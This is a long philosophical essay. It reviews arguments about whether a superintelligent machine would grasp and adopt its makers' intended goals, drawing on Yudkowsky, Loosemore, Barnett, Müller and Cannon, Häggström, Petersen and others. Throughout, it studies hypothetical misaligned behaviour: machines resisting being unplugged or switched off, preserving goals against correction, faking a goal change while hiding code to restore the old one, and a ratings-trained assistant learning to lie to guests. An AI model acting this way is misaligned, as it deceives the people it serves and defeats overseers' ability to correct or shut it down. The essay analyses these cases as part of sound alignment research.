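Yudkowsky's strongest argument applies even if the machine's concept of a human smile matches Hibbard's exactly. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it becomes powerful, it can wire their faces into a permanent smile. Its makers would have rewarded the wrong thing. Hibbard could fairly object that he proposed rewarding happiness, of which smiles are only one sign, and that people with wired faces aren't happy. But a machine might learn to produce any sign of happiness it could measure, whether or not anyone was happy.

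### The singularity paradox, Pinker and Brooks

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy named this puzzle the Singularity Paradox. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) describes it as the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". He imagines that a machine told to "make all people happy" might perform lobotomies, fix smiles in place by surgery or give everyone a daily cocktail of cocaine and other drugs. It might also kill everybody, since "all people are happy" is logically true when there are no people. Yampolskiy expects the machine to choose whichever method is fastest or needs the least computation. Hibbard had used the apparent contradiction to dismiss the danger, but Yampolskiy takes it seriously and reviews proposals for dealing with it, from outlawing more powerful processors to keeping the machine in sealed hardware.

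The psychologist Steven Pinker sides with Hibbard. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he considers a machine that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls stories like this "self-refuting". They require engineers gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders of understanding. Pinker argues that choosing well between conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means in context are part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build an intelligent machine and forget to include them.

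This is a good argument against the idea that an intelligent machine would misunderstand what people mean, but another passage in Pinker's essay weakens it as an argument against the wider danger. He writes that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone because goals are extraneous to intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is very close to Bostrom's thesis. A machine that interprets an order correctly still needs a motive to act on its interpretation, and on Pinker's account its intelligence doesn't provide one.

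Pinker also describes intelligence as a collection of separate gadgets, each with its own knowledge, rather than a single power that solves every problem. If he is right, a machine could have some excellent gadgets and some poor ones. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that outperform humans at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or answer a question well in one wording and badly in another. Brilliance at one task is therefore weak evidence of good sense at another, though taking over the world would require good sense at a great many tasks.

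As Pinker points out, engineers usually test machines before relying on them. He notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. But Hibbard's machine would pass its tests as long as pleasing people was its only way to get smiles. Tests could catch the fault only if they gave the machine a convincing opportunity to get smiles another way.

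The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) denies that any real program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. He compares AI to horses, which have their own desires and are stronger than people, yet people have used them for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. But a horse can't plan to subvert its owner's society, so the comparison is reassuring only about machines less clever than their owners.

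Brooks accepts that software can optimize for a bad measure of success. For example, someone who has just bought a plane ticket keeps seeing ads for flights to the same city, which Brooks blames on poorly designed evaluation functions rather than super-capable intelligence. Yudkowsky's side worries about what would happen if much more capable software optimized for a bad measure. Brooks's main objection doesn't address that worry, because he assumes the dangerous machine fails to understand the harm it does.

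### Loosemore's nanny

Loosemore gives the most detailed version of the objection in his 2014 paper. Its title refers to a story by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a related story from Yudkowsky's institute, a machine rewires people's brains so they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that most people would question the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed this. He finds it odd to call a machine that proposes the same thing superintelligent.

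He then imagines the nanny's programmers objecting to the drip. They remind her that her reasoning can go wrong and tell her that this plan, which violently conflicts with their intentions, is an example. The story works only if she replies that she doesn't care. Loosemore thinks this reply requires a "doctrine of logical infallibility". Under this doctrine, once the machine reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may be wrong, even when it meets evidence that it is.

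A superintelligence would know many reasons to reject that doctrine. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and new information can overturn what it knows. Engineers may have changed its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects. It also has to cut its searches short for lack of resources, so some of its conclusions depend on where it stopped. Loosemore argues that no coherent system could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question.

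He blames the stories on the assumption that the machine would have a particular design, which he calls a Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as statements built from clearly defined symbols. A separate part of the program holds the goal, also as a statement, breaks it into smaller goals and looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. One bad goal statement can therefore ruin everything such a machine does.

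Loosemore prefers a design he calls Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, made of many small units, which may have no clear meaning individually. Weak constraints link the units, which all keep adjusting until they satisfy as many constraints as they can. The system's motives work the same way as its thoughts, so a lot of context affects every decision. He says that nobody has built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, whereas human beings, who numbered about seven billion when he wrote, are swarm relaxation intelligences.

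A rough calculation shows why this design is attractive. Suppose a nanny compares the drip with a four-day working week by three standards: measured pleasure, people's agreement to the plan and their freedom to see friends. The drip scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for the others. The shorter week scores 0.5 for pleasure and 1 for each of the others. If all three standards count equally, the shorter week wins by 2.5 to 1. A machine that considered only pleasure would choose the drip. Loosemore's system would balance many considerations in a similar way, though without explicit sums.

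However, the result depends on the weights. If pleasure counts ten times as much as each of the other standards, the drip wins by 10 to 7. Considering more standards protects people only if the system includes the right ones and gives them enough weight. Loosemore's seven billion examples include torturers, who hear and understand their victims' protests but continue anyway.

His description of the technology has turned out to be more accurate than his opponents'. Most of the adjustable numbers in a language model have no clear meaning on their own, and nobody writes the model's goal as a statement in a separate part of the program. He was right that a story about a single faulty line of code needn't apply to every intelligent machine.

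### No ghost in the machine

Loosemore's doctrine of infallibility concerns the nanny's beliefs, but her plan also depends on her goal. She could admit that her reasoning is fallible, listen to the protest and conclude that her programmers never wanted the drip. If her final goal is measured pleasure, that conclusion gives her no reason to change the plan. Her "I don't care" would be a mistake in logic only if her goal were to do what the programmers intended.

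Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* argues against the idea that an intelligent machine would review its own program and correct its makers' mistakes. It repeats stories about beginning programmers, one of whom wrote a program for oatmeal cookies that began by telling the computer to preheat the oven. Another's program printed a shopping bill before calculating it, so every total came out as zero. He thought the computer should have reordered the steps, since the right order was obvious. Yudkowsky's point is that there is no one inside the computer to whom it could be obvious. He writes that "The program is the AI," so there is no separate AI that receives the program as instructions.

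The student was wrong about his own program, but he was asking for something possible. A spreadsheet works out the order of its own calculations because somebody wrote software to do that. Similarly, engineers could build a machine that checks its plans against what its makers meant. Loosemore proposes code to do this checking, and says Yudkowsky also thought it an extremely good idea. But Yudkowsky warned that a machine aiming to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might achieve this most fully by rewiring their brains.

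Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without checking first. The answer depends on how the checking code is written. Loosemore has in mind a rule that forbids any major action without the programmers' consent, and rewiring them first would break that rule. Yudkowsky is thinking of code that maximises a satisfaction score, which rewiring the programmers would be an effective way to raise. Engineers could choose the rule, though they would still have to define a major action and genuine consent.

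In 2013, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and getting a heap of ashes. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help, and nobody had built this one to hate him. He concluded that it knew what he meant but didn't care.

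Loosemore replied that critics had misunderstood him. He was arguing that a planner capable of choosing the dopamine drip over everybody's objections would make similarly nonsensical decisions elsewhere, including when people tried to unplug it. He was not claiming that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" would be too dumb to do harm. His reply is strong if the machine chose the drip through muddled thinking. But if its goal is simply high pleasure readings, the plan makes sense despite people's objections, and the machine could be fully competent at preventing them from unplugging it.

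### Why the goal might come first

Bensinger objected to relying on the finished machine's understanding of its makers to set its goal. Under this plan, they would program it to grow more intelligent, find out what they really wanted and then adopt that as its goal. But they have to write this instruction into an early version of the machine, which he called the seed, before it can understand them. Their code has to pick out "what we really wanted" for a program that doesn't yet have the concept of wanting. If they get that code slightly wrong, the machine will become intelligent while pursuing the wrong goal. It will later be able to see the error, but it will have no motive to correct it unless the seed already contained one.

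Bensinger also gave reasons to expect intelligent machines before a reliable way to set their goals. More people were working on intelligence, and it helps with nearly every goal, so even a machine with the wrong goals would have reason to become smarter. He thought it was easy to reward a machine for getting smarter but hard to reward it for improving its answers to ethical questions. Developers today can at least try to reward better ethical answers by having people or other models compare them.

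Yudkowsky's institute made the same point about understanding with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because creatures that enjoyed it left more offspring. People have known this since Darwin, but they still use contraception, because learning what evolution selected for doesn't make them want it.

This is an excellent counterexample to the claim that understanding one's maker leads to sharing its aims, but it is a poorer guide to how often training will go wrong. Nobody supervised evolution, so nobody could explain its goal, inspect a brain or step in when the first contraceptives appeared. The creatures it shaped had no concept of reproductive fitness, so selection couldn't have attached their desires to it. Developers can question a system, stop it and train it again, and a language model has a rich concept of what people want before anyone trains it to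 be helpful. As the essay on dumb superintelligence pointed out, this is the reverse of the order Bensinger assumed.

### What GPT-4 seemed to show

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares more optimistic. He claimed that they had expected value specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 made it look easier. People often misreport him as saying that the three had expected machines to be ignorant of human values. He agreed that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that they thought making it care would be a further problem.

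Barnett's argument relies on the difference between understanding values and specifying them. A machine that knows what people value may lie about it or say nothing, and then nobody can use its knowledge to rank outcomes. GPT-4 answered when asked, its moral judgments were usually reasonable, and it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected engineers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone, or that it had completely solved even this part of the problem.

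The record supports him well. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), by two writers from the institute, argues that human values are "complex and difficult to specify". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett replied that he didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like the broom's.

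Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because developers have to get the goal into the part of the machine that chooses its actions, and a complicated goal is harder to put there accurately than a simple one. A correct description of the goal elsewhere in the machine's knowledge isn't enough. Soares likewise remembered people saying that an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Bensinger said that the main problem was aiming a superintelligence at any chosen goal at all.

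One critic of Barnett replied that a very short program could also telephone a random stranger and ask what was good. This would give engineers a value function with roughly human judgment, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and have access to everything the system was considering. This is an advantage because it makes good advice available at every step, but safety still depends on the system following that advice.

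One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that they hadn't expected machines to handle language so well before matching people at science in general. Yudkowsky allowed that language models might help a little if human sentences became central to how a machine thinks, since people could then read its reasoning. But he thought the opacity of neural networks was much worse news.

Barnett seems right that the institute's writers presented value specification as a serious difficulty in its own right. Yudkowsky is right that solving it doesn't give a machine a motive to act on those values. A fair reader could accept both positions and become somewhat more hopeful, because engineers who can say what they want have at least one fewer way to fail.

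### Whose judgment counts as "human values"?

Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they sometimes meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked to judge a case, and GPT-4 performs impressively by that standard. Yudkowsky sometimes meant a much higher standard, coherent extrapolated volition. As Yampolskiy quotes him, this is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. Surveys can't reveal what people would wish for under those conditions, because nobody has done that thinking yet.

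Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over whether to keep her alive artificially. Suppose an AI learned to tell the living from the dead using pictures of people in ancient Greece. It couldn't learn from those pictures whether withdrawing her life support would be murder, because the Greeks had no life support and never faced the question. People had to argue about the case, using considerations that had played no part in sorting the earlier examples. A powerful machine would create many more situations that nobody had thought about.

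Barnett thought this standard was too high for the question. In Yudkowsky's story of a genie who throws somebody's mother out of a burning building, the genie needs only to make the ordinary judgments that the wisher would make, such as preferring his mother unhurt. Yudkowsky also recommended starting with machines that do limited tasks, and said he would accept a powerful one that completed a crucial task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A machine curing a disease would need a good idea of which side effects people would hate, but it wouldn't need to settle moral philosophy. Barnett has the stronger argument here. The higher standard matters only if people let a machine make decisions about the long-term future that they have not thought through.

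### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and that this process gives a system drives that nobody chose. The book's companion website similarly claims that current methods could produce an enormous variety of goals. Misread orders are not central to this argument, because a company could state its wishes perfectly, and its system could understand them perfectly and still have different goals.

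Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. Critics of Mechanize say that its work will destroy the world. The complaint in the paper's title is somewhat persuasive. Hibbard's machine behaved well while it was weak, and Yudkowsky treated this as no evidence about how it would behave later. If the same reasoning applies to language models, no amount of good behaviour could count against the prediction until it was too late. Brooks had similarly objected that nobody can refute arguments that give future AI unlimited, magical powers.

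But a prediction that is hard to test early can still be true. Researchers can also test parts of this one now by looking for systems that correctly state what their makers want and then do something else.

### When the order is in plain language

The broom and the dopamine nanny are built with an order as their goal, so a badly worded order gives them a bad goal. A request to a language model is part of the text it responds to, not its goal, and how it responds depends on its earlier training. This makes the story of a machine that takes a sentence too literally much less convincing. A current model that controlled Mickey's broom would very probably stop when the cauldron was full, and if it didn't, somebody could tell it to stop.

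Misunderstandings will still occur, as they do between people. Someone who asks an assistant to clear out old files may have forgotten that her tax records are among them. In a case as new as Schiavo's was, the speaker may not have decided what they want. A careful system can ask, but a daughter who tells it to "look after my father" hasn't told it what to do in circumstances she has never imagined.

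The more serious problem now arises in training. Suppose a hotel chain trains a booking assistant by rewarding it for the ratings guests give after each conversation. A guest asks for a quiet room when only rooms facing the motorway remain. If the assistant tells her so, she will probably give it a low rating. If it assures her that the room is quiet, she will rate it highly because she won't discover the lie until later. Enough training of this kind could teach the assistant to lie, even though it understood her request and could explain why the lie would make her angry. The boat that circled the lagoon had a similar fault in its rewards, but unlike the assistant, it didn't understand the task it was meant to do.

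The chain's mistake is a failure of value specification. One possible remedy, based on Barnett's argument, is to have a second language model read each conversation and judge whether the guest would approve if she knew the truth. This is a better measure than her rating, and it would be very hard to write as a formula. But the assistant would then be learning to satisfy the second model, which can also make mistakes. The second model would catch the lie about the quiet room only if it had access to information about the motorway.

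## Whether general intelligence includes judging one's own goals

People sometimes give up their goals, including goals that others trained them to have. A hotel clerk whose pay depends on guests' ratings, for example, might notice that he lies to people for a living and decide that good ratings aren't worth it. If a machine could do the same, its makers wouldn't have to specify its goal perfectly, because it could find the fault in a bad goal for itself. Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for AI catastrophe leaves out this ability because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

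### One word in two premises

They reconstruct the argument in three steps:

1. Machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So such machines could cause human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise concerns general intelligence, and its defenders imagine an agent like a person but better at everything, including designing even better machines. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible for instrumental intelligence because that kind of intelligence takes its goal as given.

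General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but a defender can't conclude from this that whatever holds for instrumental intelligence also holds for general intelligence. A person can swim at any level without knowing any first aid. Every lifeguard can swim, but the job also requires first aid, so a lifeguard can't be ignorant of it. Similarly, general intelligence might include some other ability that rules out certain goals.

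The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing throughout, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn. Suppose it means general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. They see four ways in which a superintelligent machine might fail to do the same. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but not inclined to. It might reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the result. They find all four implausible because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. But this only shows that general intelligence allows such revision. People also write songs, but a machine could presumably outwit them without doing so, and it might not need to revise its goals either.

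If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, programs that play Go better than any person already have it. They threaten nobody, because their calculations cover only the board. A dangerous program would also have to take into account its power supply, its opponent and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a program that could do this would have more than instrumental intelligence.

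### The soldier, the general and the Go machine

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult who lets a child win at chess also looks beyond the immediate task, because he sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon think a machine would need this ability to look beyond its immediate task in order to escape human control. They ask why a machine that could see the relevance of everything else would fail to see the relevance of examining its own goal.

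The general doesn't quite support Müller and Cannon's case. She gives up the battle to win the war, but nothing in the story requires her to ask whether the war is just. A paperclip machine could be excellent at the same kind of reasoning, closing one factory to make more paperclips elsewhere. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, takes the widest view of all, but as Müller and Cannon note, it cannot revise its reward function. Real machines may work differently, but AIXI shows that an agent can in principle take a very wide view without examining its goal.

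Their other illustration is a hugely improved Go program, which they call AlphaGo+++. They list fourteen thoughts it might have. People who fear AI suppose that the program could reach the first four:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would help it achieve its goals.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.

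The other ten thoughts are supposedly out of reach. They include the thoughts that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination may involve suffering and violate people's rights, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it if all else is equal, and that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon say the line between the two groups seems arbitrary.

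They are right that a superintelligent machine could think about all of these subjects. But several of the ten thoughts combine a fact with a judgment about what to do. One is that stabbing a person hurts and that the machine should therefore avoid it. Like the robot that sedated the child, the machine could know that stabbing hurts without treating the pain as a reason to avoid stabbing. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can therefore draw a non-arbitrary line between knowing such facts and being moved by them.

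### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He considers the four ways a machine might fail to act on reflection about its goals and rules out two. A superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals would be worse than people at something people can do, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He also rules out a machine that adopts a new goal but never acts on it, because he takes a machine's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve.

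That leaves a machine that could reflect on its final goal but doesn't, and one that reflects on it but keeps it. Häggström is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect. It would constantly review its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. People find it useful to step back and consider their lives as a whole, and they seem to do this more than other animals. A superintelligence might do it even more, but he admits that this is a wild extrapolation and that how often it reflects may depend on its design.

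Bostrom is more confident that a machine which did reflect would rarely change its final goal. Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is the number of paperclips. It expects to make another 50 billion if it keeps its goal, but none if it switches and closes its mines, so it keeps its goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any final goal, which is why Bostrom counts goal preservation among the instrumental goals that most intelligent machines would share.

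The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow focus on paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, judged by some deeper standard, and then pursue that. This answer is partly true by definition, since it treats any machine that changed its goal for such a reason as having had a different final goal all along. Häggström concedes the answer is slightly circular, because it assumes a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. The answer also leaves open which kind of machine engineers are likely to build.

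Häggström deals with the fourteen thoughts by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A thought may be accessible because the machine can consider whether it is true, or because the machine can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can. But the more intelligent a mind is, the less likely it is to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go machine might likewise consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility and reject it as false, because if "utility" means the number of games it wins, and everything else is equal, killing everyone has a utility of zero.

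That answer is inadequate, because Müller and Cannon were plainly writing about harm, and taking "negative utility" to mean "fewer wins" changes the subject. Häggström has a better answer that uses a meaning independent of the machine's goal. If "negative utility" means a reduction in the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, the machine could agree that killing everyone would have negative utility and still care only about Go. He accepts that his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, but he doubts that there are.

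Häggström also suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. He thinks one of the closest human approximations to the paperclip machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. But many addicts want to be rid of their craving, and they can judge it by other things they care about, such as their mothers. A machine with several final goals might also be able to judge one of them by the others, but the paperclip machine has only one final goal and so has nothing else to judge it by.

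### Bargains that would change a goal

Even the paperclip machine would give up its goal in some circumstances. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures it and reads its code. The captor orders the paperclip machine to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. It would do so under either of the two classical theories of rational choice, but would apparently refuse under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory intended partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

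*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) sets out three conditions that would probably hold in most cases where a machine changes its own goal. The machine must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see, at least partly, what its goal is.

A machine whose goal is to have more paperclips can sometimes get more by changing that goal. Suppose Alice can help it gain ten paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with three fewer. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would gain it nothing, so it would break the promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. But if the machine visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise is worse for it than losing three paperclips, she can trust it. She then helps, and the machine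 gains seven paperclips instead of none.

Miller and colleagues open with a story in which a paperclip machine makes this kind of bargain with its programmers, who could turn it off. It first gives their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and later gives equal weight to paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

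A machine with a worthless goal could come to adopt something like human values this way, but only if people had power over it and could check the change. It would serve its original goal even better by only pretending to change, or by hiding a virus in its code that would later restore the old goal. A machine that became the most powerful agent around before anyone could bargain with it would probably keep its goal. But Miller and colleagues expect that if many equally matched machines were competing to survive, each would give up almost all of its original goal in favour of one that helped it influence the others. Humans would benefit only if treating them well helped a machine survive.

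A machine that accepts such bargains can also end up with a goal opposed to its original one. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each changes its goal to give equal weight to both products. They then meet a stronger machine whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. Suppose war would leave 10 million of each product, and surrender would leave 30 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goal, war scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 and surrender scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 30 = 15, so they surrender. The former paperclip maker now aims to reduce the number of paperclips, although it had a good reason for each change. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad for its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

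These cases count against what Miller and colleagues call strong orthogonality, the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept a weaker claim, that more or less any such combination is possible in at least one environment.

### Learning what a paperclip is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that "make paperclips" is not a clear goal, although the argument so far has treated it as one. A machine would have to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap as soon as anyone used them. It would also have to decide whether an ordinary clip still counts once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less of a threat. Programmers couldn't answer every such question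 in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its own final goal.

Petersen sees a problem with this, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its final goal by some standard, then that standard was already its real final goal. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value warmth and good cheer over money, readers think his new values are better than his old ones.

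His solution is to use coherence as the standard. The machine would try to make its beliefs, desires and possible plans fit together, without treating any of them as beyond question. Coherence is too formal to be a goal, but it can rule goals out. For example, the machine would have to change a goal that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres, or a goal of making clips from a material that doesn't exist.

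Coherence may not be enough to make a machine kind. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could devote himself to maximising suffering. He therefore adds an argument that begins with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a similar person, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves to cooperate.

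Software can copy itself, so a machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carried on its goal. Petersen thinks it would also see itself as carrying on the goals of its predecessors, including the people who designed it, and it could work out why they wanted paperclips. If the designer were a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, her goals would have grown out of other people's, and the machine would find no sharp line between hers and theirs. It would then look for coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly ethical reasoning.

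If he is right, learning a complex goal leads to human values. The argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's successors back to its designers. The machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will determine how many paperclips there are in future. Its designers' wishes no longer affect that number unless the designers can still interfere. Learning why they wanted paperclips would change what the machine did only if it already aimed to do what they intended.

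Petersen also assumes that a machine can get a complex goal only if someone writes it in or the machine learns it by reasoning. But evolution gave people complicated tastes in food and faces without anyone writing them down or any infant working them out. Training might give a machine complex goals in the same way.

Uncertainty about its goal doesn't necessarily make a machine cautious either. Petersen discusses a proposal in which a machine gives each possible goal a probability of being the right one, then chooses the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose it gives an 80 per cent probability to a goal that counts only useful paperclips and 20 per cent to one that counts all paperclips. It can make either 100 useful clips or 1,000 microscopic, useless ones. The useful clips count under both goals, so they score 100, while the microscopic ones score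 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The machine therefore makes the microscopic ones, even though it gives only a 20 per cent probability that they count.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He accepts that engineers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size. A machine built to make such paperclips would have nothing to learn about its goal, so his argument wouldn't apply to it.

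### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler question whether a rational machine needs to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, which they argue doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

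Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints all Monday but doesn't press the button, and on Tuesday she leaves the wall half finished. According to Southan and colleagues, she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had, because she worked towards the goal on Monday and no longer had it on Tuesday.

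Some philosophers understand instrumental reason in a way that supports including the judgment of one's own goals in general intelligence. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way, 2010) argues that reason requires people either to intend the necessary means to their ends or to give up those ends. On this view, a student who wants to be a doctor but won't study can satisfy the requirement by giving up that goal.

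One critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on Monday, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it, so pressing the button is as necessary as buying paint. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answer that if she threw away the paint, she would fail on Tuesday at something she still wanted to do, but if she gave up the goal, she would not. The critic has the better argument, because Marian wanted a blue wall on Monday, and that is a different aim from avoiding failure at whatever she happened to want on Tuesday.

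The difference between these aims can be written as two sums over the coming days:

Σ V₀(sₜ) and Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world on day t, V₀ measures its value by the goal the agent has today, and Vₜ measures it by whatever goal the agent has on day t. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day. If it keeps its goal for three days, both sums come to 30. Suppose instead that tonight it could switch to a goal of sitting still, which would score 100 a day. If it switched, the first sum, which uses today's goal, would be 10 + 0 + 0 = 10, so a machine that maximises that sum keeps making paperclips. The second sum would be 10 + 100 + 100 = 210, so a machine that maximises that sum switches to the easiest goal it can find.

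In an online discussion of the paper, Southan said that the argument was not about either kind of machine and did not predict what any machine would do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claimed only that dropping the goal isn't instrumentally irrational. This is compatible with Gallow's finding in *Instrumental Divergence* that even agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards preserving them. Such a bias doesn't require machines to keep their goals, but it would be enough to make most of them do so most of the time.

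If Southan and colleagues are right, a superintelligence's goals are easier to change than Bostrom supposed, but they needn't change for the better. For example, a machine that maximizes paperclips might switch to maximizing staples. Their argument would also mean that engineers who managed to give a machine good goals couldn't rely on its instrumental rationality to make it protect those goals.

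### How much depends on the word

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of intelligence is neutral, because the word evaluates as well as describes, much as "health" does. The paper uses "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. Researchers could instead define intelligence to include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. By that definition, a machine that outwitted everyone in order to make paperclips would lack an important kind of intelligence.

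Defining intelligence differently would not make such a machine less dangerous. Müller and Cannon don't think highly capable instrumental AI would count as superintelligence, but they accept that it could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage. They add that they could be wrong and that the risk deserves investigation. To this extent, the two sides disagree about what to call the danger.

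They also disagree about whether a machine with such wide abilities would in fact start to question its final goal, and where that would lead, which a definition can't settle. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal changing until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal. At the other extreme, every machine would end up with the same goal. There might also be a limited number of final goals, each reached from many different starting goals. Engineers would then have to give the machine a starting goal that led to a good final one. Human reflection gives some support to this last possibility, since thoughtful people can spend years examining their goals and still reach different ones.

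Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also ask which of two kinds of machine people should want. The first would pursue whatever goal its designers chose and be unable to question it. The second could help people decide which goals were worthwhile, and could refuse the ones it judged worthless. It might refuse to turn the world into paperclips, but it might also refuse to be switched off if it thought its own project mattered more than its makers' wishes.

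## Whether seeing what is right would move a machine to do it

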